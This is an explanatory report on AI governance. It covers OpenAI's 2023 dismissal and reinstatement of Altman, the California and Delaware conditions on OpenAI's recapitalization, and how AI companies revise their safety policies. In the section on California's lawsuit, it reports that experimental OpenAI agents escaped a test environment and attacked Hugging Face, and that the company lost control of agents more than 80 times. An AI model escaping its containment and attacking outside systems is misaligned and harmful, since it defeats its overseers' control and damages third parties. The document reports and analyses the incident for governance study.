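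By Saturday, investors were pressing for Altman's return and the board was discussing it with him. Microsoft's lawyers were preparing a new company that could employ him. The directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI, but the talks ended quickly.

Altman came to the office on Sunday to negotiate. The talks failed, and the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video site Twitch. Microsoft then said it would hire Altman and Brockman, and it offered jobs to the rest of the staff.

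On Monday, employees sent the board a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned. By one count, 745 of about 770 employees signed. Murati's name came first, and Sutskever signed too.

The two sides reached an agreement late on Tuesday. Altman returned as chief executive, though he and Brockman did not get their board seats back at first. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and the economist Lawrence Summers.

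The investment firm Thrive Capital was due to lead a sale of employees' shares at a valuation of $86 billion. Altman's removal put the sale in doubt, but it went ahead after he came back.

### The review and the trial

As part of the agreement, Altman accepted an investigation, which the new board assigned to the law firm WilmerHale. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm read more than 30,000 documents and found that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down. It concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Altman then rejoined the board.

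That phrase is less significant than it seems, because a board doesn't need to prove that it must dismiss a chief executive, only that it decided to in good faith. The summary also criticised the old board for acting quickly, without a full inquiry, and without giving Altman a chance to respond. OpenAI released no full report, so outsiders can't judge the evidence behind either finding.

Many more details became public when Musk's case reached trial in 2026. Sutskever had written the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, a record of his sworn testimony from October 2025, he said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. He sent the memo as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought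 Altman would make the discussions disappear if he learned of them.

Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati. The memo also repeated things she had told him about other people, which he hadn't checked with them. When a lawyer asked why, he answered, "It didn't occur to me." He called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. He had not expected staff to feel strongly about the removal either way.

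The board's concerns had some support. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*, quote Toner's testimony that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board had been extremely concerned that OpenAI released ChatGPT without any communication with the board. Altman denied trying to deceive the directors and spoke of "misunderstandings", according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

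Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports that Murati described Altman as deceptive at times, yet wanted him to stay and asked the board for a fuller justification. She feared that the company would fall apart. Toner thought Murati could have prevented that by publicly supporting the decision. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which side would prevail and didn't realize that her own support would decide the outcome.

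### Why the dismissal failed

Four explanations for Altman's return are common: the board prepared badly, the staff's wealth depended on him, Microsoft was ready to hire everyone, and no successor was available. They overlap, but the evidence for some is much better than for others.

Poor preparation is the best-documented explanation for why Altman's removal didn't last. The directors had no explanation they were willing to publish, so employees and investors heard a serious accusation without evidence. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he couldn't get clear answers from them either, and called the episode "amateur city" (Courthouse News). The directors had kept their plan secret because they feared Altman would stop them if he found out, so almost nobody outside the board was ready to defend the decision on Friday afternoon.

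The lack of a successor made this worse. OpenAI had three chief executives in three days, and two outsiders reportedly turned the job down. A board that dismisses a leader needs a successor the staff will follow, but OpenAI's board chose an executive who had privately criticised Altman and wouldn't endorse his removal. The directors could have learned this by asking her to commit to supporting the removal before they signed it.

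The evidence about staff wealth is weaker. Employees stood to gain from the share sale, and their stakes could be large. Josh Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, testified in 2026 that his was worth more than $50 million. If he had held the same fraction of the company in 2023, it would have been worth about $5 million at the price in the planned sale. But nobody has published a breakdown of who signed the letter and how much they owned. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that Sutskever's stake had reached about $7 billion by the time of the trial. Having a stake hadn't stopped him from voting for the dismissal. He said he changed his mind because he feared that OpenAI would be destroyed. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v Altman day 9 Microsoft OpenAI witnesses defend evolving partnership* (2026) reports that he called his vote to reinstate Altman "a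 Hail Mary".

Since 97% of employees signed, other motives must have mattered too. Some surely admired Altman. Others may have found it hard to refuse when their colleagues were signing. Toner has said that many feared retaliation if they didn't support Altman.

Microsoft's offer probably decided the outcome. Toner testified that it "changed the calculus for us" about how to serve the nonprofit's mission and made the threats to leave much more credible (Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). Employees who resigned en masse would otherwise have lost their income and access to computing, but the offer let them keep working together under Altman at a company that already had a licence to OpenAI's technology.

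Nadella testified that hiring Altman and his colleagues could have cost nearly $25 billion, according to The American Bazaar. That is about $32 million for each of 770 people, though senior staff would presumably have received far more than the average. The share sale alone is therefore a weaker explanation, because employees who moved might have kept much of their wealth.

Microsoft didn't start the revolt. Brockman and the three researchers had resigned on Friday, and investors were lobbying for Altman on Saturday, before any public offer. Nadella said he made the offer because employees were already planning to leave. Investors had also shown interest in backing a new company led by Altman, so without Microsoft's offer, staff might still have found somewhere to go, but more slowly. A slower exit would have given the directors time to publish their reasons and find a leader.

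The board kept its legal power after Sutskever changed his mind, since three of the four remaining directors could still have outvoted him. They gave way because winning the vote would have left them in charge of a laboratory with hardly any staff. When executives warned that letting the company be destroyed would betray the mission, Toner replied that it could be consistent with the mission. Her reasoning makes sense if closing the laboratory would have stopped dangerous work, but most of the work would have moved to Microsoft, which had no charitable duty.

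The crisis also gave Microsoft some influence over who joined the new board. Nadella objected to two candidates with ties to competitors and suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who later became a director. He testified that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his views, and that the board was free to ignore them (GeekWire). The board did have that freedom formally, since the outgoing directors made the appointments.

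A better-prepared OpenAI board might well have succeeded. In November 2019 the directors of McDonald's dismissed Steve Easterbrook for a relationship with an employee, although the share price had roughly doubled under him. They named the head of the US business as his successor the same day, and he took over without a revolt. Easterbrook had admitted breaking a simple company rule, and no rival was offering to hire all the head-office staff. OpenAI's directors had neither advantage, but they could have had a successor ready.

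### Leaders whom nobody can outvote

Altman had no special voting rights. At some other technology companies, the founder holds super-voting shares, which carry more votes than ordinary shares, often ten votes each. If a founder owns 10% of a company in ten-vote shares and everyone else has one vote per share, the founder has 100 votes to the others' 90, or 53% of the total. Any stake above about 9.1% would give that founder a majority.

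Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta in this way, holding roughly an eighth of the stock but three-fifths of the votes. Meta's directors could vote to dismiss him, but he could then replace them. In 2019 about 68% of the votes cast by outside shareholders supported a proposal for an independent chair, but it failed because he opposed it. Anthropic's founders together hold similar power over general votes, though the company's trust elects most of the board.

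A founder can be forced out even with a majority of the votes. Travis Kalanick resigned as chief executive of the taxi company Uber in June 2017 after five large investors demanded it, although he and his allies held super-voting shares. Adam Neumann controlled most of the votes at the office company WeWork, but he stepped down in September 2019 when its stock market listing was failing and it badly needed cash. Both men had lost the support of people whose money the company needed. Altman had no votes to protect him, but he had the support of his company's funders and staff.

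Research on ordinary companies suggests that voting control makes leaders' jobs more secure. Economists usually test this by measuring how much more likely a company is to replace its chief executive after bad results. *Governance with Poor Investor Protection* (Volpin, 2002) studied companies traded on the Milan stock exchange between 1986 and 1997. Many had a controlling shareholder whose share of the votes was much larger than their financial stake. Top executives were less likely to lose their jobs over poor performance when the controlling shareholders were executives themselves, when one shareholder had full control, and when the controlling shareholders had rights to less than half of the company's profits.

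*Ownership Structure and Top Executive Turnover* (Denis, Denis and Sarin, 1997) found a similar pattern in the United States. When managers and directors owned more of a company's stock, the company was less likely to replace its top executive, and turnover depended less on the share price. Replacement was more likely when an outside investor held a large stake. The study measured ownership in general, so it is only indirect evidence about super-voting shares.

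Neither result proves that protected leaders should have lost their jobs, since a founder with a long-term plan may deserve to survive two bad years. But Masulis, Wang and Xie (2009) found in *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* that the more insiders' voting power exceeded their financial stake, the more chief executives were paid and the more they made acquisitions that hurt shareholders. All three studies measure leaders by financial results. They don't test whether a board can remove a leader who is making plenty of money, which is what someone worried about safety needs to know.

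### Asking a court to remove a director

Courts rarely step in when a board can't or won't act. Judges leave the choice of directors to whoever has the right to elect them, and the choice of a chief executive to the board. The laws that allow courts to order removal therefore set a high standard and limit who may request it.

Section 5223 of California's Corporations Code lets a court remove a charity's director for fraud, dishonesty, gross abuse of authority or breach of certain duties, and bar that person from re-election for a time. A director, the attorney general or a group of the charity's members can bring the case, and the number of members required is never more than 20. If a charity has no members, only its directors and the attorney general can sue. In an ordinary California company, holders of at least 10% of the shares can sue.

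Delaware's law is stricter in that it first requires a criminal conviction or a civil judgment that the director was disloyal to the company. The company, or a stockholder acting for it, can then bring a second case, and the court can remove the director only if it finds that the director acted in bad faith and that removal is necessary to prevent irreparable harm. OpenAI is a Delaware corporation based in California, so a claimant might also have to argue about which state's rules apply. Musk asked a court to remove Altman, but his case ended before the judge ruled on that request.

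Winning such a case might change little. The remaining directors usually fill the empty seat, and they may be the removed director's allies. Removing a chief executive from the board also doesn't remove him as chief executive. In 2018 the US securities regulator sued Musk over misleading posts about Tesla and asked a court to bar him from running any public company. Two days later it settled, and Musk agreed to pay a fine and step down as Tesla's chair for three years, but he remained chief executive. Forcing him out altogether would have risked hurting the shareholders the regulator was trying to protect.

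### The case for leaders who are hard to remove

Defenders of entrenched leaders can also cite OpenAI's crisis, in which four directors, relying partly on claims nobody had checked, nearly destroyed the company in a weekend. A leader with secure control can plan research that takes years, and staff and customers can make their own plans expecting that leader to stay.

Secure control also lets a leader refuse investors who want quick profits. The votes that protect a reckless founder would also protect one who delays a profitable model for safety reasons, if shareholders revolt. Founders who started a laboratory because they feared what AI could do may care more about safety than a manager whom a later board hires to raise revenue.

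Trusting a founder with lasting control is reasonable in some cases, but it is hard to check in advance whether the trust is deserved, and harder to correct a mistake. Altman testified that OpenAI's founders didn't think AGI should be under one person's control, "no matter how good their intents are". He recalled that when Musk was seeking control, the others asked what would happen to that control if he died, and Musk suggested that it might pass to his children. An heir to a founder's shares may care less about safety than the founder did.

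Sutskever now doubts that good character will decide who leads. He expects whoever is in charge of AGI to be skilled at using power. He compares the choice to "choosing between different politicians", although voters can remove politicians.

The OpenAI case gives mixed evidence on whether the leader or the board cared more about safety. Nadella said he had proposed mostly general business leaders for the new board because he didn't think safety was the problem. But in August 2024 OpenAI appointed Zico Kolter, an AI safety researcher, to its board, and he later testified that he had not seen the company put profit ahead of safety. His testimony is some evidence, but not conclusive, because he was a serving director testifying for the defence.

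### How a second attempt could go

We would learn more from a better-run dismissal at a leading AI company than from further argument about the one in 2023. Suppose outside lawyers had checked the evidence, a respected successor had agreed to take over, and the board had published its main reasons on the first day. If nearly all the staff still threatened to leave, the 2023 board's mistakes would look much less important, and formal power over a popular leader would mean little in practice. If most stayed, the 2023 board's failure would seem to have more to do with its methods than with its powers.

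OpenAI's records could show sooner whether employees with few shares signed the letter as readily as those with millions of dollars at stake, and how many employees had threatened to resign before Microsoft made its offer.

A stock market listing will also change the staff's incentives. Once employees can sell shares on the market, they no longer depend on a private sale that the chief executive's dismissal might cancel. They can also diversify, which leaves them with less to lose if the board removes the chief executive. But the share price would react to a removal within minutes, and a sudden loss of $100 billion in market value might frighten directors as much as a letter from the staff.

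## Can conditions set at approval be enforced afterwards?

OpenAI's directors answer to officials outside the company as well as to each other. In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware let the company's recapitalization close in return for a list of conditions. If they can enforce those conditions, officials can approve a deal without giving up their influence over it. Otherwise, the attorneys general lost most of their bargaining power when the deal closed.

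### How the attorneys general reviewed the plan

Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review on 9 October 2024, after learning that OpenAI planned to convert its nonprofit into a for-profit company. Her office hired independent lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to analyse the deal, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). She coordinated with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who ran his own investigation.

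Under the plan OpenAI published in December 2024, a public benefit corporation would have run the business while the nonprofit paid for work in health care, education and science. The Delaware department credits "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general for OpenAI's decision in May 2025 to keep the nonprofit in control. This is plausible because either could have opposed the deal in court. But Musk's lawsuit and a public campaign were also putting pressure on OpenAI.

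The new plan didn't satisfy the critics. Not For Private Gain wrote to both officials that month to warn that the new company's directors would still have no primary duty to the mission unless OpenAI wrote one into the company's certificate of incorporation. The consumer group Public Citizen wanted the officials to reject the deal, and its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* argued that OpenAI had operated as a for-profit company since at least November 2023. The final terms gave Not For Private Gain part of what it had asked for, a duty to put the mission first in decisions about safety and security.

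### The California memorandum

The California Attorney General's Office (2025) and OpenAI set out their agreement in a memorandum with 28 numbered clauses, dated the day before the deal closed. Neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent.

Clause 2 confirms that while the nonprofit holds Class N stock, it alone appoints the directors of the business and can also remove them. Other shareholders can remove directors too, but only by a two-thirds vote and no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) cites the company's certificate for these limits.

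Outside shareholders would struggle to remove a director whom the nonprofit supported. The nonprofit holds a stake of about 22.3%, so if each share carries one vote, holders of about 86% of the other shares would have to agree. The nonprofit would then choose the replacement.

Class N stock also carries vetoes, listed in clause 7. The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its stated mission, sell most of its assets, issue more Class N stock or weaken the rights attached to that stock. With some exceptions, it also needs approval to create other shares that can vote in the election of directors. Without that last rule, the company could create enough new voting shares to outvote Class N stock.

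Under Clause 8, OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. If delaying a model by two months would make it safer but lose $3 billion in sales, the directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could weigh the lost sales against the added safety. OpenAI's directors must ignore the lost sales, though they could still consider whether the delay would hurt the mission in some other way, such as by letting a less careful rival get ahead.

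The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee oversees how the company develops and releases models. It can require changes or halt a release even if the model passes OpenAI's risk thresholds. A contract between the nonprofit and the business must give the committee an effective right of approval over safety and security decisions, and OpenAI must send that contract to the attorney general. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the board of the business, but he can attend its meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get.

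Several clauses keep the attorney general informed. Senior managers of the business must be available to meet his office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee must be available twice a year. The nonprofit must also give at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of four changes:

- a change of control of the business
- a change to the mission in the business's charter
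- a charter amendment that ends the nonprofit's sole right to appoint directors or materially reduces its other Class N rights
- a move of either headquarters out of California

The attorney general can hire experts to review such a change at the nonprofit's expense. The 21 days don't start until OpenAI gives complete notice.

Delaware's statement of no objection contains most of the same conditions, judging by the paragraphs that Not For Private Gain cites from each document. It mainly adds a second official, Jennings, who can act on them. OpenAI is a Delaware corporation, and the memorandum uses Delaware law as the standard for its directors' duties, so Jennings could bring a case even if a future attorney general of California lost interest. She has said her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom".

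### Weak points in the text

Nearly all of the nonprofit's control depends on its Class N stock, and clause 2 lets the nonprofit's own board decide whether to give it up. Suppose that in 2029 investors offer the nonprofit $30 billion in extra shares if it surrenders that stock. Most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the board of the business. They could argue that $30 billion would pay for a great deal of medical research. If they accepted, the nonprofit would lose the right to appoint directors and the vetoes in clause 7.

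The attorney general would probably get 21 days' notice of the offer, because surrendering the stock would almost certainly change who controls the business. But the notice clause doesn't mention surrender, and it covers changes that the nonprofit consents to, so OpenAI's lawyers might argue that it doesn't apply to a step the nonprofit takes itself.

Notice also doesn't let the attorney general refuse the change, and once the 21 days are over he has to persuade a judge to stop it. The wait is shorter than the one for large mergers. The memorandum lets the attorney general ask for more information but doesn't say that the 21 days pause while he waits for it. Still, 21 days is enough time to ask for an injunction, particularly for an office that already knows the company.

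Under Clause 24, disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Critics had earlier questioned the scope of the California office's authority and which state's law applied, as OpenAI (2025) acknowledged in a letter to Bonta. By consenting to a California court, OpenAI made at least one of those arguments harder to revive.

The memorandum sets no fines, appoints no monitor and contains no procedure for undoing the recapitalization if OpenAI breaks its promises. A judge could order OpenAI to keep them, which would work well if it had failed to publish a report, but badly if directors had let profit influence a decision to release a dangerous model, because the model would already be in use. The attorney general would also have trouble proving what the directors had considered.

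Clause 22 may be more useful to him than any of the specific conditions. In it he agreed not to object to the recapitalization, provided that OpenAI had left no material facts out of what it told him. If he learned that OpenAI had withheld a material fact, he could argue that his promise no longer bound him, and he would have a good explanation for why his office had let the deal close. The clause doesn't cover what happens to a completed deal, though, so he would still need a court to undo it, and OpenAI would argue that investors had relied on it.

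### Is the nonprofit's control real?

Robert Weissman, the co-president of Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*). Transformer describes the two boards as virtually identical and says their members largely defer to Altman. A director on both boards who wanted the nonprofit to overrule the business would have to overrule a decision he had helped make.

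Not For Private Gain shares the concern about overlapping boards but judges the outcome less harshly. It says the restructuring goes against OpenAI's mission but is a "substantial improvement" on the first plan. The table summarises its comparison.

| Feature | Structure from 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
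| Nonprofit's control | Over management | None | Over safety and security, and the choice of directors |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI | Yes | Not by default | Yes |
| Nonprofit's financial interest | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Roughly 9% to 19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares |

The promise to stop competing comes from OpenAI's 2018 Charter. The memorandum requires the business to publish the Charter and describes it as the principles the business will use to pursue its mission. But Not For Private Gain points out that the promise isn't in the business's certificate of incorporation, where it would be legally binding.

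Not For Private Gain mostly compares legal powers, and the nonprofit clearly kept more of them than OpenAI first proposed. Weissman instead asks whether anyone will use those powers. The nonprofit's board did use its power in 2023 when it fired Altman, but it gave way and reinstated him within days.

Not For Private Gain adds that Class N stock could work against its purpose. If most of the nonprofit's directors are loyal to the business, the stock mainly protects them from large shareholders such as Microsoft. The nonprofit also has a financial reason to favour speed, because it will receive extra shares if OpenAI's stock price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. A safety committee that often delays models could make that less likely.

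### The first year

Some evidence now suggests that the safety committee does use its power. Kolter testified at the Musk trial that it had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models, that its requests for more data had held up others, and that nobody had resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026) welcomed this but noted that nobody outside OpenAI knows when the delays happened or why. If both came before October 2025, they are weak evidence about the new structure. Either way, they are evidence against the claim that the nonprofit has never restrained the business.

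OpenAI had until late October 2026 to appoint a second director who would sit only on the nonprofit's board. In July it appointed two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. On 9 September it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to the nonprofit's board only. The share of the nonprofit's directors who sit on both boards has fallen only slightly, from seven of eight when the deal closed to nine of eleven.

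The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the deal's first year, accepts that Christiano's appointment met the requirement. It clearly did under Delaware's terms, which require at least two directors who don't serve on the other board. California's terms are less clear, requiring "at least one current NFP director", besides Kolter, to serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" meant someone who was already a director in October 2025, one of the seven overlapping directors should have left the board of the business. The attorney general could reasonably decide that appointing a new safety expert was better than having an existing director leave that board.

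The *OpenAI Report Card* overstates what other clauses require. It treats the memorandum as requiring the nonprofit to staff its safety committee properly, but the text only requires the business to supply whatever staff and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs. If the business and the nonprofit disagree, the nonprofit's board decides. The board could therefore demand a team of full-time safety reviewers, but no clause requires it to. By September 2026, Not For Private Gain had found no public evidence of any staff dedicated to overseeing the business, although the nonprofit had hired people to make grants.

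The review also criticises OpenAI for dropping safety from its mission statement. A scholar quoted by Fortune (2026) thinks the new wording signals that OpenAI now values profits more than safe products. The change may well be a bad sign, but clause 3 protects the mission as it appears in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, so OpenAI can shorten a statement published elsewhere without breaching the clause.

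Conflicts of interest are harder to police. Most of the business's directors must be independent, but its own board decides who qualifies. The *OpenAI Report Card* points to a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, signed about two months after the memorandum, when Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo personally held Cerebras shares. A stricter clause would have let the attorney general challenge the board's judgment directly.

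OpenAI's first public report on its mission was due around the end of October 2026, and it is unclear whether the company has published it. Not For Private Gain wanted the report to explain which decisions count as safety and security, because the contract that defines the committee's approval rights isn't public. The memorandum requires only that the report demonstrate progress, so a promotional account of medical breakthroughs might be enough. It also doesn't make OpenAI's notices or its meetings with officials public, so outsiders may not learn whether the attorney general has privately stopped a change or ignored one.

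### California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack

The first major test of OpenAI's safety duties came from an accident in July 2026, when experimental OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Around 700 AI agents were involved in the attack, according to Not For Private Gain. On 27 June, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed testing three days later.

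These appear to be decisions in which OpenAI may consider only its mission. The safety committee's remit covers both the development and release of models, so it could have asked for the tests to stop. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the warning signs. OpenAI later said that the committee would oversee the investigation.

Bonta's office opened its own investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of the month. On 16 November it filed suit in San Francisco against both OpenAI's nonprofit and its business. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

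California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. Those laws apply even to companies that have never signed an agreement with the state, so Bonta could have brought these claims without the memorandum. They also offer remedies that the memorandum lacks. He wants the court to order OpenAI to end the danger, pay penalties and give up any profits from the alleged violations.

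The penalties could be tiny or very large. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) gives the amount as $2,500 per violation for each defendant. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two defendants, they would owe:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

If it instead counted every user misled by OpenAI's safety promises, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion for a million users. A company that raised $122 billion in one round could pay either amount, so an order to change how it tests models would probably matter more.

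The complaint also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and heavily summarised records. If that is true, the regular meetings required by the memorandum had not given the state the information it needed. Under the memorandum, OpenAI will work with the office to provide "timely information about its operations", but that promise is tied to preparing for the meetings. Subpoenas are a stronger tool, but they have not produced everything the state wants.

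The suit is good evidence that a regulator can take a company to court a year after letting its deal close. It is weaker evidence that the conditions of approval work, because the attorney general sued under other laws when something went wrong. He can also win without undoing the recapitalization.

### Conditions in merger and hospital cases

Regulators have attached conditions to deals for decades, with mixed results. In a 2017 review of its merger orders from 2006 to 2012, the FTC judged that more than 80% had maintained or restored competition. Every sale of a complete business succeeded, compared with about 70% of sales of selected assets. However, the FTC was evaluating its own orders, and most of them required a sale that officials could check once. Officials could also check once that a second nonprofit director had been appointed, but it is much harder to check that the mission comes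 first in every safety decision, because the checking has to continue indefinitely.

Live Nation, a concert promoter, made continuing promises of this kind when it merged with the ticket seller Ticketmaster in 2010. It agreed not to punish venues that used other ticket sellers. In 2019 the Justice Department concluded that the company had repeatedly broken this promise. In January 2020, nearly ten years after the merger, a court extended the conditions by five and a half years, appointed a monitor and added an automatic penalty of $1 million for each further violation. The department sued to break up the company in 2024.

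Hospital sales are closer to OpenAI's case because state attorneys general often review them under charity law. In 2019 the hospital company HCA bought Mission Health, a nonprofit in North Carolina, for about $1.5 billion. The state's attorney general had agreed not to object after HCA promised to keep important services open for ten years. In December 2023 he sued, accusing HCA of failing to maintain emergency and cancer care. HCA denied breaking the agreement. A breach would be harder to detect at an AI company, because patients and doctors can see when a hospital closes a cancer unit, but few outsiders can tell when a safety review has become less thorough.

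Conditions can also disappear in a bankruptcy. In 2018 a federal judge let Santa Clara County buy two California hospitals free of conditions that the state's attorney general had imposed three years earlier. If OpenAI ever had to sell its business through a bankruptcy court, the buyer would probably ask for the same treatment.

These cases suggest that attorneys general can enforce conditions after closing but tend to do so only once the harm is visible. Early enforcement would require someone inside or close to the company to report problems regularly. The memorandum gives that role mostly to OpenAI's own directors and managers.

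### What a share listing would change

OpenAI could probably sell shares to the public without giving California 21 days' notice, because a listing that left Class N stock intact wouldn't change who controls the business, alter its mission or move its headquarters. Not For Private Gain has therefore asked OpenAI to confirm that the nonprofit's powers and the safety committee's contract will remain in force after a listing.

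The disclosures OpenAI would have to make to new investors might reveal more about the safety committee than the memorandum has. But public shareholders might press the nonprofit to give up its Class N stock, as investors often do when one holder has special voting rights. If the nonprofit agreed, the attorney general would have to decide within weeks whether to fight a change that millions of shareholders wanted.

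### Evidence that would settle the question

A lawsuit for breach of the memorandum would be the clearest test of whether the conditions can be enforced, and it would reveal most if it concerned a safety decision in which the directors had considered profit. The attorney general would need minutes or messages to prove that they had, and a judge would have to decide what remedy makes sense after the model's release. A court order requiring OpenAI to publish a missing annual report would show only that the easy conditions can be enforced.

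The Hugging Face suit could produce some of that evidence, even though it relies on other laws. Because the nonprofit is a defendant, the state can ask for its records, which could show whether the safety committee knew about the escaped agents before 7 July and whether it discussed stopping the tests. If the committee knew and chose to continue for reasons connected to its mission, critics of the structure would have to dispute its judgment. The right to halt a model was of little use that summer if nobody told the committee about the agents.

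OpenAI could answer another part of the question now by publishing the dates of the two delays Kolter described, how long each lasted and what the committee asked for. A delay of several months to a profitable model after October 2025 would be strong evidence that the nonprofit's control is real. If both delays lasted only a few days and came before the restructuring, they would barely weaken Weissman's objection.

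## How to write safety commitments that can be reversed or enforced later

AI companies rewrite their safety policies much more often than they change who owns or controls them. OpenAI has restructured twice since its founding in 2015. Anthropic put five versions of its main safety policy into effect between February and July 2026. Anyone drafting a safety commitment therefore has to deal with policies that are too easy to drop and structural changes that are too hard to correct if they prove to be mistakes.

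### How easily safety policies change

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its models. The chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so nobody outside the company and its trust has to agree.

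In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped that commitment in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) explained that capability levels had proved more ambiguous than it expected, that governments had acted slowly, and that the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build alone. Anthropic turned those safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. It also promised regular reports on the risks of its models and a public list of safety goals that it doesn't treat as hard commitments.

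The pause had always been conditional. Williams and Freund, writing for the research centre GovAI in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point to a footnote that would have let Anthropic relax its safeguards if competitors weren't using similar ones. They disliked the revision at first but came to prefer it to a promise the company wouldn't keep. But according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the blog thezvi, many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word.

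Williams and Freund also fear that other companies will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own promises. If they do, Anthropic will find it harder to restore the pause commitment than it was to drop it, because it would have to slow down alone among less cautious rivals. A policy change can therefore become practically irreversible too, even though the board could reverse it at its next meeting.

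Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, tested whether companies usually weaken their policies when they revise them. Zhu collected every public version of twelve developers' safety frameworks and traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. Of the 306 existing commitments that changed materially, 230, or 75%, became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. That figure leaves out 173 new commitments. If every addition counts as a strengthening, the share of weakenings falls to about half:

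230 / (306 + 173) = 48%

Some additions surely matter less than what the companies removed, so the overall balance is hard to judge. But companies plainly both strengthen and weaken their commitments, and readers often can't tell which they have done. The companies' own accounts missed 64% of material changes under Zhu's strict test, and 30% under a looser one that gave credit for naming the general area of a change. On the strict test, they left out 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. The exact percentages should be read with some caution, because language models did much of the coding and no second person checked it independently. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) adds that a company may simplify its public text while tightening its internal practice.

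Voluntary policies sometimes work as written. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's own framework, which requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic met one of its public goals, a better method of attacking its own safeguards to find weaknesses, almost three months early. In April it gave its trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. But both companies took these steps by choice. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) objects that laboratories define safety, judge their own compliance and revise their commitments without giving the people affected any way to contest them. Two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company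 was rewriting the same framework.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has the same weakness. President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it. It lists four layers of protection: internal controls, a team that checks them, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements.

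The accord had no deadlines until the companies agreed to some on 3 December. Each company is to form its team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim to" have a board committee review compliance by that January date, according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The accord names no enforcer and sets no penalty, though a company that missed every deadline might face embarrassment and stricter laws later.

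### Money and votes held in reserve

The simplest way for investors to keep some power over a company after a deal closes is to hold back part of the money. In a staged closing, investors pay in instalments as the company meets conditions. With an escrow, they pay everything at once, but a neutral bank holds part of it until an agreed date or event. SoftBank's 2025 investment in OpenAI used such a condition to encourage a restructuring. Investors could also use one to reward a company for keeping a safeguard.

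US states have used escrow to secure claims that might arise decades later. After their 1998 settlement with the largest tobacco companies, they required manufacturers that hadn't joined it to deposit money in escrow for each cigarette sold and leave it there for up to 25 years, in case a state won a judgment against them. The protection an escrow provides depends on its release terms. Some manufacturers concentrated their sales in a few states and used a formula in the law to get most of their deposits back early, until the states closed the loophole.

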